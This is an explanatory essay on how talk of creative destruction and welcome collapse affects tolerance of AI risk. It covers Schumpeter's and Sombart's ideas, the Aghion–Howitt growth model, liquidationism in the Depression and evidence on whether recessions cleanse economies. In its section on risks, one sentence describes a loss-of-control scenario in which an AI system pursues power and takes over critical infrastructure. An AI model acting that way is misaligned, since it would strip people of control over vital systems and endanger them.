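# How Talk of Creative Destruction and Welcome Collapse Shapes Attitudes to AI Risk

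## What the rhetoric claims and how its effect can be measured

Creative destruction is the process in which innovations replace older products, firms and jobs. The economist Joseph Schumpeter popularized the phrase in 1942, and people have since applied it far outside economics. In its wider use, it supports the argument that people should accept, and perhaps even welcome, the damage done by a new technology, a crisis or a collapsing institution because something better follows. That argument now comes up often in disputes about artificial intelligence, where it bears on how much danger people will tolerate and which safety rules they will support.

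People who make the argument can mean quite different things by it. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, predicted "whole classes of jobs going away" in his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*. He treated this loss as a drawback of a change that would also make the world rich so quickly that governments could consider policies once out of reach. He expects people to adapt, as they did after the industrial revolution.

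*AI Could Fix Higher Education by Breaking It* (2026), a commentary from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, concedes that students who coast through college on AI may think less well as a result. But it argues that by making higher education "maximally pointless", AI could quickly do what reformers have failed to do for decades and open the way to "a different, better equilibrium". The commentary presents the damage as a purge that brings about the reform.

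One way to tell the two apart is to imagine offering each speaker the same gains without the damage. Altman would have every reason to accept. The offer would make little sense to the Foundation for American Innovation, because in its argument the collapse of the old college is what forces the reform.

### Three claims about one closed newspaper

Altman's position is an example of the by-product claim, which holds that destruction is a side effect of innovation worth accepting for the gains. It is the mildest version of the argument and probably the most respectable. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, holds that AI "will undoubtedly result in creative destruction", with some jobs lost alongside the advances. An article on the economics site Econlib gives a fuller argument based on precedent. Amazon now has more than a million robots, yet it employs over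 1.5 million people, nearly double its 2019 figure, and the internet wiped out clerical work while creating millions of computing jobs that didn't exist in 1990.

The cleansing claim goes further, holding that destruction itself clears the way for something better, so preventing it does harm. Katherine Dee (2026) expresses this claim in the title *Let AI eat the universities*. She complains that a private four-year degree often costs over $70,000 a year and prepares students for a labour market that no longer exists.

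The welcome claim is that the end of the present order, or of humanity's dominance, is desirable in itself. Someone can hold it with or without expecting good things to follow.

A real closure helps show why the difference matters. In June 2026 the publisher Paddock Publications shut Monday's Pub, a newspaper in Anna, Illinois, along with more than a dozen others. The Local News Initiative's *Land of Lincoln, Land of Loss* (2026), from Northwestern University, attributes the year's wave of closures mainly to slumping print advertising and a rise of nearly 18% in the price of newsprint. AI was therefore not an obvious cause of this closure, but it is a growing problem for newspapers. Flynn and Fischer (2026), in *Link economy breaks as AI reshapes web traffic*, report that US visits to top news sites fell from about 68 million in November 2024 to 47.6 million in August 2026, though the drop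 looks larger because November 2024 was a presidential election month. Suppose that AI had closed the paper in Anna because readers now got their answers from a chatbot, and that a legislator proposed a liability rule making AI companies pay local papers for the readers they took.

The by-product claim is that readers gain more from instant free answers than they lose when the local paper closes. This can be checked by comparing the gains with the losses. The Local News Initiative counted 170 newspaper closures in the United States between July 2025 and August 2026, against 75 new local outlets in the latest year, and found 238 counties with no local source of news. Figures like these should make someone who holds the by-product claim less sure of it. That person would oppose the liability rule only if it cost more than it saved, and might support a cheap one.

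The cleansing claim is that the closure frees readers, advertisers and reporters from a form that was failing anyway. The objection to the rule is then that it would work, keeping Monday's Pub alive and leaving no room for a successor. This can also be tested, but with a different kind of evidence. In October 2026 a nonprofit called Southern Illinois Source did launch to cover the area's news deserts. But the state press foundation and a university journalism school started it with a $100,000 grant, in a region where one surviving daily has three news reporters for an area the size of Massachusetts and New Jersey combined. It is doubtful whether this counts as "better", and the paper's closure was hardly necessary for it.

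The claim that collapse is welcome does not depend on anything replacing what is lost. Someone who thinks the professional press is part of an order that ought to go will be glad to see a newspaper close, and will object to any rule that preserves it, even one that costs nothing. Counts of closures and start-ups could not change this person's mind.

Speakers do not always fit neatly into one category. In June 2024 Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, said that some creative jobs might disappear, "but maybe they shouldn't have been there in the first place" (Fortune, 2024). Altman, at the same company, accepts that this kind of harm is a loss, while Murati questions whether it is. Sreedhar Potarazu (2026) raises the same doubt at greater length in *It's time to clean house*. He points out that employment statistics count a worker who makes something valuable and a worker who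 moves paper between departments in the same way, so losing the second job may do society very little harm. Strictly, this is still the by-product claim with a lower estimate of the harm, but the talk of cleaning house moves it towards the cleansing claim, and a listener could easily come away with that stronger view.

### The risks and the measures against them

The harms so far are all transition risks, meaning harm done while society adapts to AI. Job loss is the standard example. Potarazu cites the most extreme of several scenarios from the AI company Anthropic, in which US unemployment reaches 11.9% by 2030 and unemployment among knowledge workers reaches 17.9%, while the economy becomes larger than it would have been without AI. Another example is failing institutions, as when a county goes into an election with no local reporter.

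Catastrophic risk is the risk of very large and perhaps irreversible harm. Examples include human extinction and a loss of control, in which an AI system pursues power and takes over critical infrastructure. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman and many prominent AI scientists signed it.

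Some risks fit both categories. A company or government that used AI to concentrate power might begin as a transition problem and become a permanent one. The distinction still matters for interpreting what people say, because tolerance of one kind of risk does not imply tolerance of the other. Altman accepts the loss of whole classes of jobs, but in the same essay he puts solving the alignment problem first, by which he means reliably getting AI systems to act on what people really want over the long term. A survey question about "the risks of AI" combines both kinds of risk.

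A safety measure is any rule or practice meant to reduce either risk. The main ones are:

- testing, in which developers or governments check a system for dangerous abilities or behaviour;
- audits, in which outsiders inspect a company's safety practices;
- release approval, in which a regulator must agree before a system goes on sale;
- liability, which makes companies pay for harm their systems cause;
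- a slowdown or pause in development, such as the six-month halt to the training of the most powerful systems that the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit, called for in 2023.

Legislators often combine several forms of regulation. California's bill SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, combined mandatory testing with an oversight board and legal liability. People may oppose such a bill because they accept any of the three claims, or because they think it would not work.

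### How the rhetoric could matter, and what evidence it would leave

An argument can be widely repeated without having any effect. Talk of creative destruction could affect how people treat AI risk by changing minds (persuasion), by drawing together people who already agree (attraction), or by giving policymakers a respectable reason for something they want on other grounds (justification). These can all happen at once, but each leaves different evidence.

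Persuasion is the easiest to test, using a framing experiment, which gives randomly chosen groups different descriptions of the same matter and compares their answers. For example, researchers could randomly split 2,000 adults into two equal groups. Both would read a forecast that AI will eliminate many jobs, but one group's version would include an extra sentence saying that such upheavals have always cleared the way for better work. Everyone would then answer the same question, such as whether the government should have to approve powerful AI systems before their release. Because the assignment is random, the groups are alike on average in politics, age, income and everything else, so any gap in their answers larger than chance would produce can be attributed to the extra sentence.

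How large is that? Suppose 60% of the first half support release approval and 55% of the second. The standard error of the gap, its typical chance variation, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.60 \times 0.40}{1000} + \frac{0.55 \times 0.45}{1000}} \approx 0.022,$$

or 2.2 percentage points. The true effect then plausibly lies anywhere between about 1 point and 9. An effect of two points would usually disappear in the noise of a study this size, and to have a four-in-five chance of detecting it researchers would need roughly 9,500 people in each group. So when a small experiment finds "no effect", that mostly rules out big effects.

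Even a large, careful framing experiment usually shows less than its headline suggests. It can show that particular words are able to change particular answers, but not whether they have changed public opinion. Its subjects read one text once and answer within minutes, while people outside the study meet the argument over years, from sources they have chosen and alongside rebuttals. The effect of a single reading may also fade within days. On the other hand, if the comparison group has already absorbed the idea from a decade of startup talk, the extra sentence will have little further effect and the experiment will underestimate the idea's influence.

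A poll might find that people who believe technology always creates more jobs than it destroys are also more likely to oppose requiring approval for AI releases. This correlation could arise because the argument persuaded them, because people who already opposed approval were attracted to the argument, or because something else, such as trust in business, led them to both opinions. The best way to distinguish these explanations is to interview the same people repeatedly and see whether the exposure to the argument or the opinion came first. However, *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) lists the lack of high-quality tracking studies as one of the critical gaps in the field.

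Their review gives other reasons for care. Results depend heavily on the wording, order and timing of the questions and on who answers them. In a database of about 1,800 questions about AI, from studies conducted between 2014 and 2023, the vast majority of the public opinion survey questions ask what people think. Far fewer ask what they feel or do, and Dreksler and colleagues stress that thoughts do not translate directly into actions. This is a problem for any measure of risk tolerance, meaning how much risk a person or government accepts for a given benefit, because a respondent who ticks "acceptable" has not yet taken on any risk.

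Polls can nevertheless show how many people hold a view, which experiments cannot. If very few people hold the cleansing claim, it cannot have persuaded much of the public, however well it works in experiments. Polls are much worse at detecting whether the claim attracts a small group. A slogan that brought together a few thousand founders, investors and engineers could give them money and organisation without shifting a national average by a tenth of a point.

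Justification is the hardest of the three to measure, because the person who uses the argument would have acted the same way without it. The evidence comes from speeches, bills and company statements. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), who reviewed 81 academic papers on existential risk from AI, give some examples from the opposite camp, the people who warn of catastrophe. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the Center for AI Safety's warning about extinction almost word for word in a speech to the European Parliament. This shows that the warning reached her speech, but not whether any European rule would have been different without it. SB 1047 is stronger evidence of influence because the same nonprofit helped to draft it, but the bill never became law.

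Bareis and colleagues conclude that the narrative of catastrophic AI is already "materializing in policy decisions", but these examples are not enough to support that conclusion. Personal connections are even weaker evidence, because they show access but not which ideas were shared. Bareis and colleagues count the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen's ties to Vice President JD Vance among the channels that brought existential risk to the centre of US policymaking, yet they also call Andreessen a "tech accelerationist", meaning someone who wants the technology sped up.

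An argument's convenience is weak evidence of motive, because people can profit from claims they sincerely believe. A commentator in Fortune (2026) argued that the "AI will replace you" story is useful to firms whose valuations depend on enormous capital spending. Audrey Watters, a critic of education technology, thinks in *Doctored Doom* that investors who foretell the end of college are trying to bring it about because they expect to profit. Both may well be right, but the order of events is better evidence. The American newspaper chain McClatchy made severe layoffs in late summer 2026. In November, according to Mark Keierleber (2026) in *After gutting newsrooms, McClatchy plans to rebuild itself around AI*, executives told staff that the local journalism which had long sustained the company was no longer a viable business. The talk of rebuilding followed the cuts, as one would expect if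 it served to justify them. It would also have followed them if the executives had planned both from the start, and only the company's internal records could settle which it was.

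## Schumpeter and the growth economists

People who defend a closure or a round of layoffs as creative destruction usually credit the idea to Schumpeter. But the idea is older than his 1942 book, and earlier writers disagreed about what destruction does. Some saw it as a loss that comes with making something new, and others as what makes the new thing possible.

### From Marx to Sombart

Karl Marx and Friedrich Engels wrote in the *Communist Manifesto* (1848) that capitalism gets over its crises partly by "the enforced destruction of a mass of productive forces", meaning factories, machines and other means of production. Marx later explained how this could restart an economy. When prices collapse, a mill owner may go bankrupt, but the mill still works, and whoever buys it cheaply can make a profit where the first owner could not. "What one loses, the other gains," he wrote. He still expected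 capitalism to destroy itself in the end.

The Russian anarchist Mikhail Bakunin had written in 1842 that "the passion for destruction is a creative passion, too". He meant people who tear down a political order on purpose, whereas Marx was describing a process that nobody chooses. In *On the Genealogy of Morality* (1887), Friedrich Nietzsche stated as a law that anyone who builds a temple must destroy one, and he asked readers to consider how much had been sacrificed for every ideal on earth. Hugo and Erik Reinert argued in 2006 that the idea entered economics through Nietzsche's influence on the German economist Werner Sombart.

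Some economists have gone further and credited Sombart with inventing creative destruction. To check this, Diebolt, Diebolt and Mishra read his *Krieg und Kapitalismus* (*War and Capitalism*, 1913) page by page for *Werner Sombart and the Deep Origins of Creative Destruction* (2026). Sombart never used the phrase. They found that he argued war made capitalism possible by winning colonies and forcing states to build up tax systems, credit and large armaments industries. "Here it destroys, and there it builds," Sombart wrote of war.

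His best example is about wood. Shipyards and ironworks grew up to supply navies and armies, and they used so much timber that they stripped Europe's forests. Wood became scarce, so people burned coal instead and learned to smelt iron with coke. Sombart thought this change made the whole industrial growth of the nineteenth century possible. Diebolt and colleagues translate his comment as "From destruction rises a new creative spirit."

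They call the mechanism "identical" to Schumpeter's, which goes too far, because their own comparison shows that cause and effect are reversed. In Sombart, destruction from outside the economy, through war and shortage, provokes people to invent, while in Schumpeter people invent first and the new product ruins the old one. One of Schumpeter's examples was the Illinois Central Railroad, which brought new towns to the American Midwest and was a "death sentence" for the old farming of the West. The railroad's builders did not need those farms to fail, whereas Sombart's ironmasters would have had much less reason to try coke if they had kept their forests.

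So Schumpeter's order of events fits the by-product claim, while Sombart's fits the cleansing claim. A writer who hopes AI will wreck the universities so that better ones can replace them is reasoning like Sombart, even if the phrase "creative destruction" comes from Schumpeter.

### Schumpeter's own version

Schumpeter took decades to arrive at the phrase "creative destruction". Diebolt and colleagues find that in his *Theorie der wirtschaftlichen Entwicklung* (1911), translated as *The Theory of Economic Development*, he described innovation as "new combinations" of existing resources and said little about what they displaced. In the 1926 edition, innovations undermine established industries, but he treated this only as a consequence of innovation. The phrase appears in 1942, when he called the process of creative destruction "the essential fact about capitalism".

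In *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy*, Schumpeter argued against economists who judged capitalism by how well firms compete on price at a given moment. He wrote that firms have some power over their prices in most markets outside farming, and that a theory of a stationary economy is almost irrelevant to a system that is "first and last a process of change". He thought the competition that counts comes from new products and new methods, and called it "the powerful lever that in the long run expands output", a line the Dallas Fed (2001) reprinted in a collection of his remarks.

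Schumpeter did think ruin was useful in one way. In his account, a few people in business win spectacular prizes, much larger than it would take to get them to work, and many more strive because they overrate their own chances. The threat of failure also makes people strive, because failure sometimes overtakes able people as well as incompetent ones, "thus whipping up everyone". A government that rescued every failing company would weaken this pressure even if the rescues cost nothing. But the argument depends on the fear of failing in business, and it gives no reason to leave a bankrupt firm's employees without an income.

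The rest of Schumpeter's book is hard to reconcile with citing him as an optimist. He asked whether capitalism could survive and answered, "No. I do not think it can." He expected its success to destroy it. Capitalism had cleared away the old aristocratic institutions, some of which were also "flying buttresses that prevented its collapse", and it went on to undermine institutions of its own. It would also produce a large class of intellectuals who made a living by attacking private property and the business class. According to Econlib's *Joseph Alois Schumpeter*, he took no pleasure in this, and compared himself to a doctor who predicts a patient's death without wanting it. He also never put forward a plan of economic reform, according to a review essay on the book at EH.net, an economic history site, because he thought that doing so would compromise his scientific work. Anyone who uses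 Schumpeter to argue that governments should leave AI alone is therefore adding a policy he did not propose.

### The Aghion–Howitt model

Schumpeter described creative destruction without equations. Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt supplied them in a 1992 article, and they shared half of the 2025 Nobel prize in economics for this theory of growth. Their model shows exactly what economists mean when they say that destruction comes with growth, and how little that implies about how much of the destruction is good.

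In a simple model economy, one firm at a time makes the best version of a product that every other business uses. Output rises in proportion to that product's quality, *A*. Each innovation multiplies *A* by a quality step *γ* (gamma), so *γ* = 1.1 means a product 10% better than the last. Outsiders do research to try to make the next innovation. If the total research effort is *n*, and each unit of effort succeeds at a rate *λ* (lambda) a year, innovations arrive at the rate *λn*. At *λn* = 5% a year, the average wait for the next one is twenty years.

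The winner becomes the monopolist and earns a profit *π* (pi) every year until another outsider does better, at which point the profit stops. How much is that position worth? An investor could put the money in a bank instead and earn interest at the rate *r*. Owning the firm brings in *π* a year, but every year there is a chance *λn* of losing its whole value *V*. The two investments are equally good when

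$$rV = \pi - \lambda n V, \qquad \text{so} \qquad V = \frac{\pi}{r + \lambda n}.$$

The threat of replacement therefore works like an addition to the interest rate. With an interest rate of 5% and no threat of replacement, a position that yields a profit of 10 million a year is worth 10 / 0.05 = 200 million. At an arrival rate of 5% it is worth 10 / (0.05 + 0.05) = 100 million, and at 15% it is worth 10 / (0.05 + 0.15) = 50 million.

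The arrival rate also determines how fast the economy grows. In his Nobel lecture, *The Economics of Creative Destruction*, Aghion (2025) gives the average growth rate as *λn* ln *γ*, the arrival rate times the natural logarithm of the quality step. The figures below assume steps of 10%.

| Arrival rate of innovations | Average time at the top | Value of an innovation | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
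| 0% | for ever | 200 million | 0% |
| 5% | 20 years | 100 million | 0.5% |
| 15% | about 7 years | 50 million | 1.4% |

In the model, faster growth and shorter-lived firms go together because both depend on how often someone comes up with a better product. A government that protected the incumbent from better products would also give up the growth they bring.

The process also limits itself, because people do less research when they expect more destruction in the future. Suppose a research team costs 500,000 a year and adds one percentage point to the arrival rate. While an innovation is worth 100 million, a team's expected winnings are 1 million a year, so more teams enter. Each new team makes the eventual winner's position less secure and so less valuable. Entry stops at fifteen teams, when the arrival rate is 15% and an innovation is worth 50 million, because a team's expected winnings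 then just cover its cost.

### Why the market can innovate too fast

Fifteen teams may not be the right number for society, because inventors decide based on their private winnings, which include the profit that the previous firm loses.

Suppose an entrant takes over a whole market with a product 10% better than the incumbent's. The interest rate is 5%, and new entrants replace the current seller at a rate of 15% a year. The entrant will earn 11 million a year where the incumbent earned 10 million, so the innovation is worth 11 / 0.20 = 55 million to the entrant. But 50 million of that is transferred from the incumbent, which economists call business stealing. Society gains only the extra 1 million a year. That gain continues after the entrant is replaced, because later inventors start from the better product, so it is worth 1 / 0.05 = 20 million. If the research costs 40 million, the entrant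 will do it and come out 15 million ahead, while society ends up 20 million worse off.

With a bigger improvement, the market can do too little research rather than too much. A product twice as good earns 20 million a year and is worth 100 million to the entrant, who will eventually lose the market to a competitor. Society keeps the extra 10 million a year permanently, which is worth 200 million. If the research costs 150 million, nobody will do it, even though it would leave society 50 million better off.

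These sums leave out what customers gain and the way a better product makes every later improvement larger too. Counting either would raise society's share. If the old firm could stay and cut its prices instead of being driven out at once, the entrant would take less and customers would keep more. Innovation could still be excessive. *A Model of Growth Through Creative Destruction* (Aghion and Howitt, 1990), an early version of the article, concluded that obsolescence tends to give unregulated economies "too many innovations, i.e too much growth", though this is partly offset by a tendency for each innovation to be too small.

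Only measurement can settle which of the two errors is more common. In a 2013 study of American firms, Nicholas Bloom, Mark Schankerman and John Van Reenen found that the benefits of research to other firms outweighed the business it stole from them, so that society's return was at least twice the company's own. This favours more research in general, but it does not show that every kind of research is undersupplied. Business stealing is likely to be large when a few companies race to take over the same customers.

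The model also describes only one kind of loss. An innovation destroys a firm's stream of profit, but the workers move straight into other jobs, and people who neither own the firm nor buy from it are unharmed.

### The case for putting up with the losses

Even so, a powerful argument for tolerance starts from how poor people used to be. At a Stockholm School of Economics discussion with the three 2025 laureates, the economic historian Joel Mokyr, who received the other half of the prize, said that for much of human history people were "poor, uncomfortable, and miserable". Growth took off only after 1800. Mokyr argues that this happened because people began to understand why their techniques worked, which made those techniques much easier to improve.

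Compounding makes this matter a great deal. An economy that grows at 1.5% a year for two centuries ends up almost twenty times as rich. At 1%, it ends up about seven times as rich. If a government in 1800 had protected its weavers and coachmen, and growth had been half a percentage point lower as a result, their descendants would have ended up with little more than a third of the income they could have had. John Hassler, who chaired the prize committee, concluded that "we must uphold the mechanisms that underlie creative destruction" (Manenkov, Rugaber and colleagues, 2025, *Economist awarded Nobel prize before his morning coffee or walking his dog*).

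The obvious weakness is that the people who lose and the people who gain are often different people. Mokyr acknowledges that workers in the early factories had legitimate concerns about wages and inequality, and he has written that the new machines created new jobs "at least for their descendants". The children of displaced handloom weavers could become engineers and telegraph operators, but that did nothing for a weaver of fifty. The long-run record shows that the gains were large enough to compensate the losers, but not whether they were compensated.

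In *Why Nations Fail* (2012), the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that countries stay poor mainly because their rulers block creative destruction, fearing that new industries will create rivals for power. In 1589 Elizabeth I refused William Lee a patent for his knitting machine, saying it would take away her subjects' work. Acemoglu and Robinson think she was really afraid of unrest. Two centuries later, Francis I of Austria opposed railways because he thought they might bring revolution. If Acemoglu and Robinson are right, it is sensible to be suspicious whenever a government says it is stopping a technology to protect workers.

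That suspicion fits some rules about AI better than others. "Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective", Acemoglu and Robinson's 2006 article, explains when rulers block new technology. Rulers who face strong political competition usually don't, because blocking it would only help their opponents, and rulers who feel completely secure have no need to. Elites are most likely to block it when they face little competition but still feel threatened. That describes the Austrian emperor much better than a modern elected legislature. The argument also applies to companies. A leading AI developer that lobbied for licences too expensive for its smaller rivals would be an elite blocking entry, but an audit rule that applied only to the largest developers would be hard to explain that way.

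Acemoglu does not treat creative destruction as a reason to leave AI alone. In a 2024 Project Syndicate article, he asked whether the world was ready for AI's creative destruction. In July 2026 he was one of more than 200 people, including 15 Nobel laureates, who signed a call for governments and technology leaders to create policies and institutions for AI's economic effects. According to The Express Tribune's *Nobel laureates among more than 200 experts urging action on AI's economic* (2026), the signatories warned that the change could be larger than the Industrial Revolution and happen in far less time.

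### What the laureates say about AI

Howitt has been the most worried of the three laureates. On the day of the award he told reporters that AI had wonderful possibilities but could replace highly skilled workers, and that this conflict would have to be regulated. In Stockholm two months later he said that with technological progress "Smith's invisible hand no longer guides us automatically" to results that benefit everybody. He proposed that government, business and universities act together, as they had in the United States to develop computing and the internet, and this time deal with the harm as well, but he did not say what the rules should be.

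Aghion is more hopeful and has said much more. In his Nobel lecture he put a contradiction at the centre of the theory. People innovate for the prospect of monopoly profit, but once they have the profit they can use it to keep the next innovator out. He said that regulating a market economy is largely a matter of managing this contradiction. He and others have refined the original model to allow for it. When two firms are level, competition pushes each to innovate to get ahead of the other, but a firm far behind may give up. His slides show the leaders in American industries pulling further ahead of the rest between 1980 and 2010.

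He thinks the last big wave of technology followed this pattern. Information technology raised American productivity growth from 1996 to 2005 and made a few firms enormous, but fewer new firms entered from about 2000 and the gains then faded. He told a conference in September 2026 that the same could happen with AI, since a handful of companies already dominate cloud computing and the market for graphics chips. He estimates that automating tasks alone should add at least 0.68 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade. AI's help in finding new ideas should add about 0.4 points more, according to 赵 (2026), in *诺奖得主阿吉翁：学校应保留部分“不用AI”的学习*, a Chinese report of the talk. Together these would leave productivity about 11% higher after ten years than it would otherwise have been. He thinks bad competition policy could waste this potential.

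Headlines about Aghion range from alarm to enthusiasm. On 14 June 2026 the Swedish business paper Dagens Industri ran *Nobel laureate's AI warning* (2026) with the quotation "It's a nightmare". Two days later in Barcelona, according to Ara's *The Nobel laureate Philippe Aghion assures that AI will bring one percentage* (2026), he denied that automation had destroyed jobs and warned against "over-regulation". In November, Euronews ran *Europe must embrace AI's 'creative destruction', Nobel economist says* (2026), which reported that he asked for help for new companies in the AI market, looser limits on state aid, and stronger protection for workers.

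He welcomes the replacement of old firms by new ones, but he does not welcome the same upheaval in schools, which prepare people to cope with it. He wants schools to keep part of their teaching entirely free of AI. Without such limits, he said in September, a whole generation might be unable to do arithmetic or concentrate on reading.

For workers, Aghion recommends what the Danes call flexicurity, in which employers can dismiss people fairly easily and the state supports those who lose their jobs while they retrain and look for work. In an article on interest.co.nz, he wrote that the state should cover displaced workers' salaries during this time, and that an industrial revolution driven by AI "demands nothing less". This protects workers without protecting their current jobs. He also argues, in WBJ's *Nobel laureate Philippe Aghion* (2026), that without such support, frustration over lost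 jobs could feed populism and slow progress.

Aghion argued in his lecture that protection and innovation help each other, though many people assume a country must choose between them. He compared Denmark, where the poverty rate is 5.8%, with the United States, where it is 17.8%. The comparison is suggestive, but the two countries differ in far more than unemployment insurance, and a small, rich country with high taxes may be hard to copy.

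Even if flexicurity worked everywhere, it would compensate only workers. If a publisher closed a paper like Monday's Pub in Anna, Illinois, the state would support the reporters and printers until they found other work, but readers would still have no one to report on the county board. The laureates' remarks about AI are mostly about harm to workers, along with monopoly and schooling. Neither Aghion's lecture nor the Stockholm discussion, as the school reported it, dealt with accidents or with losing control of AI systems.

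## The belief that crises cleanse an economy

The growth that Aghion and Howitt modelled continues in good years and bad. A harsher theory, which economists call liquidationism, attributes growth to the slump itself. It holds that a depression clears away firms and investments that should never have existed, and that a government that cuts the depression short leaves them in place to hold the economy back. In the early 1930s, some eminent economists believed something close to this.

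Schumpeter wrote in 1934 that depressions are "forms of something which has to be done", namely adjustment to earlier economic change, and not simply evils to suppress. LSE Business Review's *The 'cleansing effect' of recessions* (2017) reprints the passage. Schumpeter thought a recovery produced by artificial stimulus would leave part of that adjustment undone.

The economic historian J. Bradford DeLong reconstructed the reasoning behind this belief in *Liquidation Cycles* (1990), and it is better than its reputation. Businesses have to commit money years ahead, based on forecasts that are sometimes badly wrong. If developers in a boom build twice as many office towers as a city can fill, then every month that a bank or a government keeps them in business, bricklayers and steel go into more towers instead of houses. On this view, unemployment is the time workers spend between the wrong job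 and the right one, and cheap credit prolongs it.

The weak point in the belief that crises cleanse an economy is its explanation of unemployment, because people change industries all the time without a depression. In 1998 Paul Krugman asked why moving workers out of construction after a boom would cause mass unemployment when moving them into construction at the start of the boom doesn't. The Austrian economist Friedrich Hayek had a partial answer. He thought wages and prices had become too rigid to fall, and he hoped a short deflation, meaning a general fall in prices, would break the rigidity.

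### Mellon's advice

The best-known statement of the belief that crises cleanse an economy is "Liquidate labor, liquidate stocks, liquidate the farmers, liquidate real estate." Herbert Hoover, who was president when the Depression began, attributed it to his Treasury secretary, Andrew Mellon, in *The Memoirs* (1952). In Hoover's telling, Mellon said that a panic would "purge the rottenness out of the system", that people would work harder and live more morally, and that capable people would buy up what the incompetent had lost. Mellon also cited the slump of the 1870s, when his father cut short a trip to England because steel orders were pouring in again, and business was at full speed within a year. Hoover replied that Americans in the 1870s were mostly farming people, so the unemployed could go home to relatives who grew their own food.

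The attribution is doubtful. Hoover published the words two decades later, after Mellon's death, and they make Hoover look good by comparison. White (2008), in *Did Hayek and Robbins Deepen the Great Depression?*, points out that nobody has found the doctrine in Mellon's own words. After the crash of 1929, Mellon pressed the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, to cut interest rates. He also proposed an income tax cut and supported more federal construction. In 1931 he wrote with alarm about the damage bank failures did to towns. He was less keen on intervention than Hoover, but White thinks the famous words are probably a caricature.

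White also disputes DeLong's view that the Federal Reserve stood by because it had adopted the theory. Hayek's work was unknown to most English-speaking economists until 1931. Fed officials were following an older banking rule that a central bank should supply money only to meet businesses' demand for loans to produce goods. Under that rule, a collapse in borrowing looked like a reason to do nothing. The historian David Laidler has suggested that economists like Hayek lent this inaction some academic respectability. If so, their ideas served more to justify the inaction than to persuade officials to choose it.

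Whatever the officials' reasons, the results were bad. American output fell by 28.7% between 1929 and 1933, and prices fell by 25.9%. Hayek's own rule was to keep total spending steady, and White calculated that prices ended up about a third lower than they would have been under that rule. Hoover counted 5,100 bank failures in three years, by his estimate a quarter of all banks, while only 1.5% of industrial firms failed.

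The bank failures show how poorly a panic can separate sound companies from bad ones. Banks facing withdrawals could not quickly sell their mortgages, so they called in short-term business loans. A sound company with a short loan could therefore fail before a bad one with a long loan.

Hayek and his ally Lionel Robbins, of the London School of Economics, both changed their minds. Hayek said in 1975 that deflation has "no recognizable function whatever". Robbins still thought in 1971 that the boom might have been the original mistake, but he compared his old advice to refusing blankets to a drunk who has fallen into an icy pond, on the grounds that the man was too hot to begin with.

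### Which firms close when demand falls

The idea returned in the 1990s in a more careful form, without the moralizing. *The Cleansing Effect of Recessions* (Caballero and Hammour, 1994) starts from the fact that factories keep roughly the technology they opened with, so old and new ones operate side by side with different productivity. When demand falls, prices fall, and the oldest factories lose money first.

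In a hypothetical industry, five factories make the same part. Each has 100 workers and costs 5 million dollars a year to run. The newest makes 100,000 parts a year, and each older one makes 10,000 fewer, down to 60,000 at the oldest. At 90 dollars a part, the oldest takes in 5.4 million dollars a year and stays open. When a recession pushes the price down to 80 dollars, it takes in only 4.8 million and closes, while the other four still cover their costs. Average output per worker among the factories still open rises from 800 parts to 850, about 6%.

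But no factory has improved. The industry makes 340,000 parts a year instead of 400,000, and 100 people are out of work. If a new factory making 110,000 parts a year hires them after three years, the economy has lost 180,000 parts by then and gains 50,000 a year afterward, so it needs more than three and a half further years to break even. Even that assumes the new factory would not have opened without the slump.

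Caballero and Hammour saw that a slump might not close old factories, an effect they called insulation. Firms can also respond to weak demand by building fewer new factories, which limits supply, keeps prices up and lets the old ones stay open. In Caballero and Hammour's model, if building many factories at once costs no more per factory than building them gradually, insulation is complete, and a recession reduces the number of new factories without closing more old ones.

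Data from American manufacturing between 1972 and 1986 fit the idea that recessions cleanse an economy. When an industry's growth was below average, each further percentage point of lost growth went with about 0.63 points more job destruction and only 0.08 points less job creation. The carmakers of the Depression also fit this idea, according to research by Timothy Bresnahan and Daniel Raff that Caballero and Hammour cite. The plants that shut were mostly small ones that relied on craftsmen rather than mass production, and most never reopened. New plants kept opening even in the worst years, though only 22 opened between 1929 and 1933 while 105 closed.

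The gain is small, however. In a model fitted to American manufacturing, destroying the least productive 10% of an industry's jobs raises its average output per worker by 1.1%. Caballero and Hammour also warned against concluding that recessions are desirable because they cleanse the economy.

### How well recessions have cleansed since

The most detailed test is by Foster, Grim and Haltiwanger (2016), in *Reallocation in the Great Recession*. They used about 2.2 million yearly records of American factories from 1981 onwards and compared each factory's productivity with the average for its industry that year. They then looked at how this related to whether the factory grew, shrank or closed over the following year, and whether rising unemployment in its state changed the relationship.

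Foster and colleagues compared factories one standard deviation above their industry's average productivity with factories one standard deviation below it. In a year of steady unemployment, employment at the more productive factories grew about 11 percentage points faster. In earlier recessions, a three-point rise in a state's unemployment rate widened the gap to more than 15 points, as the cleansing theory predicts. In the Great Recession of 2007–2009, the gap in the hardest-hit states was only about 12 points.

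| Change in state unemployment | Gain per year, earlier downturns | Gain per year, Great Recession |
|---|---|---|
| Up 1 point | 2.4% | 2.3% |
| Up 3 points | 2.9% | 2.1% |

The gain was also 2.1% with steady unemployment, so the Great Recession added nothing to it in the hardest-hit states. This comparison uses only three years of manufacturing data, and the change in the growth gap is only borderline significant, though the matching result for closures is firmer.

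Even in the earlier recessions, the productivity gains look small next to the lost output. A sharp recession added about 0.8% to productivity. By a common rule of thumb, output falls about 2% for each extra point of unemployment, so a three-point rise means losing something like 6% of a year's output. If the 0.8% gain applied to the whole economy and lasted forever, it would take seven or eight years to make up one year's loss.

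Foster and colleagues suspect that the financial collapse made the Great Recession different, since the pattern seemed to change most among young firms, but they don't claim to know. That would make sense, because a promising young company often depends on borrowed money, while a mediocre old one may own its building. The size of this effect is disputed. In the model that LSE Business Review describes, cleansing still happens when credit is scarce, but it is weaker after a financial shock.

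Workers get stuck too. People often improve their position by moving to a better job, but few firms hire in a recession, so someone whose skills are wasted stays put. The jobs that do open tend to be temporary and badly paid. In *The Sullying Effect of Recessions*, Barlevy (2002) added this kind of job-changing to the earlier models and found that the harm to the match between workers and jobs was much larger than the cleansing. This result comes from a model fitted to data, so it is less direct evidence than the factory records.

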